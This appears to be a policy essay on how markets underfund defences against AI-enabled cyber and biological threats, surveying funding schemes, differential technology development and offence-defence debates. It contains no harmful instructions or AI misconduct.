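The market is likely to serve people who can check an answer, or who lose money when it is wrong. That covers investors, lawyers, drug companies and many scientists. Others benefit too, because the model a bank pays for may also run a free chatbot, and anyone can see the price of an inflation contract.

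Markets neglect users whose mistakes mostly harm others and users who can't pay. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users had a subscription in late 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, and free users are the ones who see advertisements. Tools for public debate have no obvious customers except governments and charities, and much of the work on them is still small and academic. *AI-Voyager* (2026), which helps citizens examine proposed AI laws from several viewpoints, had 24 people in its trial. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) studied AI agents in online discussions among people with campus accounts, starting with a four-day experiment.

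Markets may neglect local politics most. A resident deciding how to vote on a school budget may have no local newspaper, and few traders will bet on the result. A chatbot can summarise the budget for her, but it can't report what happened at a council meeting that nobody wrote about.

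## Who pays for AI that defends against cyber and biological attack?

A company that protects itself from hackers gets much of the benefit, while most of the benefit of stopping an epidemic goes to strangers. In theory, the private market should therefore be large for cybersecurity and small for biodefence, and this is roughly the case. AI can make both kinds of defence cheaper, but it also helps attackers, so it matters who gets the defences and how soon.

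### A large private market

In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that rates such incidents, estimated that the attack cost Britain £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. The carmaker bore a little over half of that. If the chance of such an attack had been 5% a year, preventing it would have been worth about £50 million a year to the company and £95 million to the country.

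So companies buy a lot of security, though less than would be best for everyone. The research company Gartner expects worldwide spending on information security to reach $247.5 billion in 2026, up 13.6% in a year, according to Software Strategies Blog. Some of that money now goes to AI, as these forecasts show:

| Spending | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All information security | 2026 | $247.5 billion |
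| All information security | 2027 | $276.1 billion |
| Tools for securing AI systems | 2027 | $4.8 billion |
| Security services that use AI | 2024 | $0.4 billion |
| Security services that use AI | 2030 | $59 billion |
| AI of all kinds | 2027 | $4 trillion |

The figure for growth in services comes from Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth*, which adds that spending on security software with AI will rise by about twice as many dollars. Much of this growth probably comes from existing products adding AI features, so it doesn't measure how much better protected anyone will be.

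Tools that protect AI systems themselves are a much smaller market, though Gartner (2026) expects it to grow by 68.7% in 2027. Spending on these tools comes to about 12 cents for every $100 of the $4 trillion that Gartner forecasts for all AI spending. Most of that total buys infrastructure such as servers, which general security products also protect, so the ratio makes AI systems look less protected than they are.

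### Who is left out

Security has large fixed costs, which are hard on small organisations. A £500,000-a-year security team costs £100 per employee in a company of 5,000 people and £25,000 per employee in a company of 20. Small companies can share the cost by buying services from a supplier. Gartner (2025) cited growing awareness among small and medium-sized businesses as a reason to expect security spending to hold up.

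Yet many small companies skip precautions that cost very little. The British government backs a certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers basics such as installing updates promptly and starts at a few hundred pounds. Only about 3% of British businesses reported following the scheme in 2024. The government says that certified organisations make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance, though the certificate can't account for all of that difference, because careful organisations are more likely to apply for it. The buyer would keep much of the benefit, so this isn't a public-good problem. Owners may not know about the scheme, or may not expect anyone to attack them.

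Public services often have old computers, tight budgets and users who can't go elsewhere. In June 2024 attackers disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures, and one hospital trust later found that the disruption had contributed to a patient's death. Synnovis put its own costs at £32.7 million. That figure excluded the losses of patients, who had no say in how much the company spent on security.

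In January 2025 Britain's National Audit Office reported that 58 critical government systems had significant security gaps, and that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 older systems were. Richard Horne, who runs the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said, "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC wants operators of critical infrastructure to use the help already available and invest far more (Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

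Free help for public bodies can also disappear. An American centre that shares warnings about attacks with thousands of state and local bodies lost its federal funding in 2025 and began charging for membership. Towns with the smallest budgets are the most likely to drop out.

Shared open-source code is the third gap, and AI has made it more urgent by finding old flaws quickly. The team behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). A large project can handle that many, but a volunteer with a day job may not be able to, and also has to sort real reports from false ones. The developer of curl, a file-transfer tool used almost everywhere, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless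 ones written with AI.

### Attacks since September 2026

Attackers have begun to use AI agents on a large scale. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined automated tools designed for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

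The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses were new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If so, the immediate problem is that too few people apply existing defences. A better AI tool will help a clinic only if somebody installs it or if the tool can do the neglected work by itself. However, the NCSC's evidence covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Today's agents are easy to detect, but the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier.

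David Chismon, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. AI can find a flaw and draft a fix, but repairs are still slow because every organisation that uses the software has to install the update. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record.

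### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can respond to a model that is good at finding security flaws by withholding it from everyone. Supporters of a strategy called differential access argue that this is often a mistake, because defenders lose a useful tool while attackers may steal the model or wait for an open one to catch up. They want developers to decide who gets a model partly by asking who could use it to protect others. The strategy has three levels:

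| Approach | Risk of misuse | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Most people, with extra help for important defenders | Subsidies for start-ups that protect power and water systems |
| Manage access | Medium or higher | Vetted defenders, whose use the developer monitors | Researchers who repair open-source software |
| Deny by default | Highest | A handful of organisations | A government team that uses the model to test other people's defences |

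Under the strategy, a developer first assesses what its model can do and decides what it wants defenders to achieve. It then considers how important each defender is to everyone else and whether that defender could use the model without leaking it. A small business ranks low on both, so the organisations that the market serves worst would be among the last to get a powerful model directly. They would benefit mainly through their suppliers. For example, a company that fixes a flaw in hospital software protects every hospital that installs the fix.

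AI companies already subsidise some cyber defence. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions on security work, and set aside $10 million in credits for defenders. In April Anthropic started Project Glasswing. It kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview off general release because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and $4 million in cash for open-source security groups.

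A head start helps defenders only if they install fixes before attackers catch up. Suppose attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders do. If a software company needs two months to find and fix a flaw, and a hospital installs the fix a month later, the hospital has three months to spare. If the hospital instead takes eight months to install the fix, it is exposed for four months. Publishing the fix may help attackers in the meantime by showing them where the flaw was. So money for installing updates may protect that hospital more than giving software companies the model another month earlier.

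Critics can fairly object that differential access lets an AI company decide who counts as a defender. It also favours organisations the company already knows, some of which are large customers. Releasing everything to everyone at once avoids these problems but gives defenders no head start, and they have thousands of machines to update while attackers need only one opening.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

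AI can also help rule out whole classes of software flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). Anthropic did this work with a partner, Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the proof impossible.

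A proof can show that no input will cause a certain kind of failure in a program, even when there are too many inputs to test. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take 585 years. A separate program checks each logical step of the proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Producing such proofs used to be very expensive; verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

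A proof guarantees only the property that someone chose to prove. The proofs for one of the libraries, which is for RISC-V chips, show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do one thing at a time. A proof of memory safety could have ruled out Heartbleed, the OpenSSL flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, but not necessarily the backdoor in XZ Utils, because malicious code need not contain a memory error.

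Anthropic and Theorem paid for this work, rather than the libraries' users, much as a few technology companies paid for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. But this time the money came before a disaster, and the work would have cost far more without AI. Someone will have to update the proofs as the code changes, and open-source projects have struggled to fund that kind of dull maintenance.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

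Biodefence has far fewer private customers than cyber defence. Some companies buy it because a law or contract requires it, as when DNA suppliers pay for screening software, but a government usually has to be the buyer.

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will start by working on early detection of biological threats and faster development of vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives these contributions:

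| Contributor | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| British government | £100 million | Public funding |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, access to models and technical support |

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its biology models. The government also hopes to attract donations. The announcement named no director, site or start date, and did not specify how many years the £100 million would cover (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The public money would come to £50 million a year if spent over two years, but £10 million a year if spent over ten.

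A lab can spend a company's credits only on using that company's AI models. It could use them to search thousands of papers, compare vaccine designs or look for unusual genetic sequences in sewage data. It would still need money for the person who collects the sewage, the machine that reads the sequences, and any nurses, freezers or factories.

Credits are also hard to value. If the lab would otherwise have bought £20 million of model use, £100 million of credits saves it £20 million in cash, and the other £80 million pays for work that it didn't consider worth the full price. The gift may cost the company much less than £100 million, since the list price of a model is usually higher than the cost of running it. So adding up the three contributions and calling the lab a £300 million project overstates what it can spend.

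But the credits still matter. A public laboratory might struggle to justify a large computing bill, and the companies are also offering restricted models. Scientists may find uses for a model that they would never have tried if they had to pay for each query.

### OpenAI's support for biodefence

OpenAI has a wider programme of this kind, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026). It gives vetted developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and helps them launch their tools. One early partner, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens DNA orders by predicting what a sequence would do, which could catch a new dangerous design that an ordinary database check would miss.

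Other early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments, and CEPI, the epidemic-vaccine fund that supported Moderna's bird flu trial. CEPI aims to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

OpenAI also gives grants for some outside work. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 applications, including a Nuclear Threat Initiative project to build an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are funding a large laboratory study of whether AI helps beginners with expert-level biology, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. A company selling biology models might prefer not to see this research, so the industry deserves credit for helping to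 pay for it, though the funders still choose the question.

### What cheap AI doesn't pay for

OpenAI itself draws attention to the limits of this help. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that "Biology is physical", and asks governments to fund facilities for testing and to support manufacturing and emergency capacity. AI can contribute something to each physical step, but most of the cost remains:

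| Step | What AI can help with | What someone still has to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and human trials | Choosing which designs to test | Staff, materials and care for volunteers |
| Manufacture | Planning production and spotting faults | Factories that are ready between emergencies |
| Air filtration | Finding the rooms where it would help most | Filters, fans, fitting and electricity |
| Stockpiles | Predicting what people will need | Masks and medicines, storage and replacements |

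Suppose a new vaccine costs £400 million, of which £40 million goes on design and data analysis and the rest on trials and a factory. If AI made the design and analysis free, the total would fall by only 10%. AI could save more by preventing failures. If it raised each candidate's chance of success from 10% to 20%, a developer would need an average of five attempts instead of ten to get one working vaccine. That would save a lot on trials, but each attempt would still need its own trials, and the factory would cost the same.

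A stockpile of reusable masks for 10 million essential workers would cost £250 million at £25 each, two and a half times the government's contribution to the AI Biosecurity Lab. The masks would work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified, and would not depend on an AI model discovering anything first.

A restaurant that pays for air filtration can't collect the benefit. Suppose filters cost it £2,000 a year and prevent 20 infections, each of which would have cost a diner £150 in lost work and discomfort. The filters are worth £3,000 a year to the diners, without counting the people those diners would have infected. But diners can't see clean air and won't pay extra for it, so the restaurant doesn't buy filters. A company is more likely to buy them for its office, because it saves on sick leave.

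Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Strategy* that these physical defences will not grow as quickly as AI improves. They write for BlueDot Impact, which trains people for such work and funds new projects, so they have an interest in attracting recruits. But published budgets support their claim that the field is neglected. By their account, the office that supports the international treaty against biological weapons has four staff and $2.2 million a year. They expect large new donations for biosecurity and say the field has too few teams to spend them.

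### Military AI has a buyer

National defence is a textbook public good, yet investors are eager to fund it. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) reports that private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025, with AI and drone companies attracting some of the largest sums. By one estimate, defence start-ups in America and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capitalists between January and October, more than double the total for all of 2024. Bego attributes the growing interest largely to the promise of high government spending and to AI's usefulness in battle.

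A technology with no private customers can still attract private investment if investors expect a government to buy it. Governments buy biodefence too, but on a much smaller scale and less reliably than they buy military technology. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the Defense Department about $825 billion, roughly 450 times what it gave BARDA and BioShield together. Armies also use up weapons and order more, whereas even a successful biodefence stockpile may go unused until it expires.

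Military funding is a poor substitute for biodefence funding. Some of it will go to protecting people, such as with systems that shoot down drones aimed at cities, but much of it will go to weapons. Bego argues that it may also strengthen civilian AI, much as earlier military contracts helped Silicon Valley. Better chips and models would help vaccine laboratories a little, but they would not add to stockpiles of masks.

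### Does corporate giving disprove the neglect?

Company gifts count against the simplest version of the claim, that commercial AI does nothing for defence unless a customer asks for it. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for drug discovery and other research that has paying customers. Biodefence groups now use the same model free of charge, much as earthquake researchers benefited from the motion sensors in phones.

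A company can afford to give models away because other customers pay for them, and it will give away the kinds of things it already sells. Free credits cost the company little when its computers would otherwise sit idle, but when computing is scarce, every hour donated to a vaccine group is an hour it can't sell. OpenAI's safety team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised, which is a reason to wait and see how many of its promised credits OpenAI delivers.

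The companies also have commercial reasons to help. A biological attack planned with one of their models would badly damage their business, and free access may turn public laboratories into paying customers. The help is still useful, but these motives make companies more likely to offer models than protective equipment such as masks.

Cash from philanthropy is more flexible. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced more than $125 million in grants for open scientific data, mostly aimed at disease in general. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) justify the grants in *Public Data for Health* by arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. But most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If AI companies lost much of their value, the foundation's budget would shrink just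 when the companies had most reason to cut back on free credits.

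## Can defensive technologies be made to arrive first?

Free AI credits and public laboratories help pay for defences, but timing also matters. A vaccine, for example, protects far fewer people if it arrives after the epidemic. Several writers have therefore proposed differential technology development, which means trying to make risk-reducing technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they counter, by speeding up the protective ones, delaying the dangerous ones, or both.

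### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that governments and funders might influence how quickly each technology arrives, and so which comes first. He thought nobody could prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because many countries act independently and no one can watch every laboratory. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

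He also wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to come early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them build defences against other technologies. Many people who use his idea today would rather delay superintelligence, so people can accept the principle and still disagree about which technologies should come first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that an extra year of delay might reduce the total risk, but that a delay of centuries would probably be unwise.

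Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguished three kinds of risk-reducing technology. A defensive technology limits the harm that a dangerous technology does. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology itself less dangerous, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. Here are some examples of each:

| Source of danger | Defensive | Safety | Substitute |
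|---|---|---|---|
| Coal power | Sea walls | Equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the power station | Solar panels |
| Research on deadly viruses | Vaccines and masks | Better-sealed laboratories | Harmless viruses that carry one protein from the deadly one |
| Highly autonomous AI agents | Programs that repair software flaws | Tests for hidden goals | AI tools that act only on request |

People can make defensive technologies arrive first only if they can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible.

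*Differential technology development* uses clean energy as its main precedent. The price of solar panels fell from about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to less than 40 cents by 2019, adjusted for inflation. Governments paid for much of the early research, and Japan and Germany later subsidised rooftop panels, which gave manufacturers a reason to expand. But coal had already been warming the planet for more than a century when solar power arrived. The 2022 version of *Differential technology development* argued that favouring safer technologies can still help late in a harmful technology's spread. That is true of damage that builds up slowly, but an engineered epidemic would leave much less time.

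### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued that people have to choose the direction of technology deliberately, because maximising profit won't automatically lead to the right one. He called his philosophy "d/acc", where "acc" is short for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It covers sturdier infrastructure, protection from disease, computer security and what he calls info-defence, such as tools for checking facts. Computer security differs from info-defence because reasonable people can usually agree on who the hacker is, but often can't agree on who is spreading falsehoods.

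Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly over who controls the protection. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it makes rules easier to enforce, while Buterin worries about the people who would run it. Suppose a city could stop an epidemic either by tracking everyone's movements or by filtering the air in every building. Buterin would choose the filters, because a government could later use the tracking system against its opponents but could do little with the filters. By the same standard, giving the strongest AI models only to selected cyber defenders is defensive but not decentralised.

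The critics Buterin found most persuasive said that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for all these defences to be ready. His follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), offers two fallbacks. One is legal liability, which would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks to cause a disaster and so give them a reason to secure it. The other is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week. The signatures would cover every chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army.

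Buterin regards both as stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now.

### Four ways to gain a few months

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to uses of AI in their 2025 proposal for Forethought. They want to speed up three groups of applications:

- tools for forecasting, checking facts and reasoning about hard questions
- tools that help rivals cooperate, such as automated negotiators and systems for verifying treaties
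- tools against particular dangers, such as automated safety research, stronger information security and early detection of epidemics

They accept that markets will produce most valuable applications fairly soon after these become possible, so anyone trying to speed one up is unlikely to gain decades. They think the gain might be only weeks or months for an application that businesses obviously want, but could be many months or even years for one with few customers.

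They suggest four ways to gain that time. For a tool that helps governments negotiate over AI, these might work as follows:

- Data and evaluation: researchers collect records of past negotiations and write a test that scores the resulting agreements. Developers can then train models to do well on the test.
- Added software and training: engineers build a program around an existing model, so that each side can tell it in confidence what it would accept.
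- Computing power: supporters persuade an AI company or a government to reserve computing for the tool. This will matter more as AI systems do more of the research.
- Barriers to adoption: someone makes a version that diplomats trust and teaches them to use it before a crisis.

Developing a protection months sooner could matter because AI is improving so quickly. If the protection would otherwise arrive shortly after the danger it counters, a small push could make it arrive first.

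Suppose that from 1 March 2028 anyone can use AI to redesign a dangerous virus so that ordinary DNA screening misses it. New screening software would catch the redesigned virus, and extra funding would finish that software six months sooner. Each month without it carries a 2% chance of an attack. The table shows three possible situations, with every date on the first of the month:

| Situation | In use without funding | In use with funding | Months exposed | Chance of an attack in that time |
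|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software is slightly late | June 2028 | December 2027 | Falls from 3 to 0 | Falls from 6% to 0% |
| DNA suppliers won't install it until a law takes effect | April 2029 | April 2029 | 13 either way | 23% either way |
| The software is very late | June 2030 | December 2029 | Falls from 27 to 21 | Falls from 42% to 35% |

Funding to finish defensive software sooner makes it arrive first if it would otherwise have been slightly late. But if suppliers are waiting for a law before they install it, finishing it sooner achieves nothing, and the money would do more good if spent on persuading them to install it early.

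When the software is very late, the danger still comes first even with the funding. But the funding then removes six months of exposure, instead of the three it removes when the software is only slightly late, so it reduces risk slightly more. If risk builds up month by month, then, Forethought may put too much weight on reversing the order. The order matters much more if attackers will strike as soon as they can, because a defence 21 months late is then no better than one 27 months late.

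Planners also won't know when the threat will arrive. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in a five-year period, and funding makes the defense ready six months sooner, there is only a one in ten chance that the threat arrives during those six months. The funding may still be worthwhile if the attack could kill millions.

### Would the tools come anyway?

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers several ways this effort might be wasted. Funders may duplicate or displace work that companies would have done anyway. Better AI may soon make the same work very cheap, or may make it obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation programs.

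Forethought replies that a market may take a year or two to respond, and that having a technology that much sooner can matter if it comes at a critical time. Path dependence can also make the benefits of an early start last. Funders can choose tools with few customers, or work that AI can't quickly take over, such as biological experiments. A good dataset will stay useful for longer than software written around one model.

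Judging by past cases, the strength of this objection depends on who the customer is. Competition alone made the most cautious AI models guess far less often within months, so a donor who had paid for that improvement would have gained little time. Free certificates for encrypted websites, however, took 20 years to become available.

A useful application may also speed up AI as a whole. Forethought expects this effect to be small for something like a negotiation tool, which might attract more investment to AI but would also draw talented people away from other AI work. Automated safety research is a harder case, because similar methods could automate the research that makes AI more powerful. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time to prepare. That is the right comparison, but nobody can yet estimate either side well, which is a reason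 to begin with tools far removed from AI research.

### Which technologies favour defence?

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. One way to measure it is to divide the attacker's cost by the defender's. If an invasion costs three times as much as stopping it, the balance is 3, which favours defence.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that no technology has a single offense-defense balance, because the costs of attack and defense depend on who is attacking and what they want. In its example, a country on a plain would have to spend three times as much to seize land from its mountainous neighbour as the neighbour would spend to defend it. But the neighbour could attack the plain for a sixth of what defending the plain would cost. The product of these two ratios, one half, is below 1,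 so both countries have reason to prefer attack, even though the mountains are easy to defend.

Walls around the plain could raise the neighbour's cost of attack until it equals the cost of defence. The combined figure would then be 3, and both countries would do better to defend. But a third country might secretly have biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would make this spread less likely, and so make an attack more tempting.

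*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose when to strike, but defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and concludes that there is no single answer for the whole field.

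Many tools can also help both attackers and defenders, as programs that find software flaws do. Forethought warns that tools for cooperation could help a small group take power and keep it, and that tools for making binding commitments could help people extort others with credible threats.

Buterin accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify, but he doesn't think the unclear cases undermine the clear ones. His argument is strong for air filters but weaker for anything that gives its owner power over other people. The Course Correct also accepts that the defender is obvious in some conflicts, such as when a lone terrorist plans a biological attack, and supports careful work on defence. It objects mainly to treating new technology as a replacement for alliances, investigations and competent government. Planners therefore need to know what a particular tool would do to a particular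 attacker and who else might use it, rather than whether biotechnology or AI favours defence in general.

### Can defence keep up?

Some critics doubt that any realistic amount of money would give defenders the advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that attackers have a strong advantage in biology because a new disease spreads by itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. They expect the same of attacks on power and water systems, because operators often can't interrupt these systems to install an update and the company that wrote the software may no longer exist. They also point to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme begun in the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles. It cost a great deal and never came close to stopping every missile.

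Protection against disease can work without being almost perfect, unlike missile defence, where a single warhead that gets through can destroy a city. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, filters, masks and tests that prevent 70% of infections reduce that number to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. Masks and filters can also be in place before a disease appears, which avoids the delay that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Their argument applies more strongly to vaccines and cures, and to diseases that spread much more easily. If each infected person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures would still leave each of them infecting three.

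Their point about old infrastructure is harder to answer. A water company that can't update an old system may have to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

Another reason for pessimism, given in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon capable of mass destruction. If there were five kinds, and defences had an independent 80% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five would be only 33%. This is a good argument against relying on defence alone, but a weak one against funding defence. Stopping four kinds of attack is much better than stopping none, and the paper accepts that the approach could avoid some risks.

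### Speeding up protection or slowing down danger

Forethought prefers speeding up protective technologies to slowing dangerous ones, mainly because people can speed up a protection without anyone else's agreement. Anyone can start building a forecasting tool, but if one company holds back a dangerous product, a competitor may release its own. Forecasters expected Anthropic's recent training delay, for example, to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Attempts to slow a technology also turn the people who want it into opponents. Forethought would still include some slowing down in its approach.

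Buterin also prefers to speed up defence, because he thinks delaying useful technology does enormous harm and countries that ignore a slowdown will get ahead. His followers may be more cautious. When he asked them whether they would prefer a dangerous technology to be monopolised or delayed by ten years, they overwhelmingly chose the delay.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a simple model to argue that slower science can make people less safe. Large organisations build defences with the newest science, and small groups attack with science that is T years old. If science advances at a rate of g each year, then:

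defence / attack = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

Here s and o measure how readily science produces defensive and offensive technology. If they are equal and small groups are 20 years behind, faster science widens the defenders' lead, with the ratio rising from about 1.5 when science grows by 2% a year to about 2.2 when it grows by 4%.

AI could shrink that lead by giving small groups immediate access to newer science. Giving them half of the science they lack would lower the ratios to about 1.2 and 1.4. Giving them all of it would lower both to 1, and faster growth would then no longer help. The model also assumes that the large organisations are the defenders, but Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

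According to *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), delaying a technology lets people learn how dangerous it is while few are using it and gives them more time to develop remedies. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that delay can increase the risk of catastrophe if the remedies come slowly. It models a rule that slows AI development to keep the danger at any moment below a limit. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main estimate, the rule raises the chance of a catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development has to stay slow for so long that a smaller monthly danger adds up to a larger total. For example, a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, while a 0.6% monthly risk adds up to about 17% over two and a half years. The result depends partly on how the model defines the danger, but it suggests that speeding up protection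 makes a delay more valuable.

Those who expect defences to fail generally prefer to restrict the dangerous technology itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger the halt and nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They propose instead that governments keep advanced chips away from terrorists and deter each other's most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage.

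Slowing AI may be more practical than Bostrom's general argument suggests. His doubts about bans applied especially to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories, but the most advanced AI depends on chips from a few factories and on data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could use this dependence to control the most advanced AI, at least until much smaller computers can do the same work.

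### Has anyone changed the order?

Economists have found that some policies changed what companies invented. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated in 2016 that Europe's carbon market had increased low-carbon patenting by as much as 10% among the companies it regulated, without reducing their other patents.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, seems to have had a larger effect. It limited CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Eugenie Dugoua compared research on CFC substitutes with research on other air pollutants, and estimated that the treaty and its later amendments increased patents and scientific articles on substitutes several times over. Restricting the harmful product sped up work on safer ones by giving companies a reason to develop them.

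Buterin cites the ozone layer as evidence that deliberate effort works. But CFCs had been in use for decades when governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the damage was slow enough for them to correct their mistake. The case shows that policy can make a remedy arrive sooner, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that would give people only one chance.

Encryption offers a closer example of protection arriving first. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited researchers to propose replacements, and cryptographers spent years trying to break each other's designs. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024, when no quantum computer was close to powerful enough to break the old codes. Companies could start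 installing the new ones before the threat arrived.

Nobody has measured how much later the standards would have come without NIST, so this case doesn't prove that a public effort is why the defence came first. The protection is also incomplete, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a suitable quantum computer. In 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to move its own systems to the new codes. The conditions were also unusually good. Cryptographers had understood the exact threat for 22 years before NIST asked for replacements, and they could test the defences without waiting for an attack. People preparing for AI-designed diseases face a much vaguer threat and probably have much less time.

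## Which funding methods work for things that markets neglect?

A funder can pay for a defence before anyone builds it or after it works. Suppose a sensor that detects airborne viruses would cost $10 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. With grants, the funder loses $10 million on each failed attempt and should expect to spend $40 million per success. With a prize, the funder pays only for a success, but must offer at least $40 million for a team to break even on average.

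The average cost is the same, but under a prize the team bears the loss if it fails, so it has to judge its odds honestly. A team that privately puts its chances at one in twenty will take a grant but won't compete for the prize. Grants are push funding, while prizes are pull funding, as were BioShield's contracts to buy vaccines on delivery. Governments can also require companies to pay for protection themselves.

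### Grants

The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, funds research on making AI follow human intentions. According to the institute, the project began with over £15 million and awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with grants of up to £1 million. The average grant of about £450,000 would pay a few researchers for a year or two. The money comes from governments, charities and AI companies. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). As of that February, a second round was expected later in the year.

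The funders pay in advance and lose their money if a project fails, but they can support work whose results nobody could sell or even describe beforehand, the kind of research Nelson expected companies to neglect. The weakness is that applicants know more about their chances of success than the funders do.

Small grants limit that risk. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* program typically offers $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing power and office space. The institute asks companies that apply to explain why they need a grant, a sensible way to avoid paying for work that investors would fund.

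### Temporary teams that build one tool

University grants are poorly suited to building some public tools. A professor's students need publications, and few can spend five years making software reliable. In 2020 Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed focused research organisations for such work. Each is a non-profit team with full-time engineers, a single goal and a fixed life of about five years. Donors usually pay in advance and lose their money if the project fails, though they can stop funding a team that misses its milestones.

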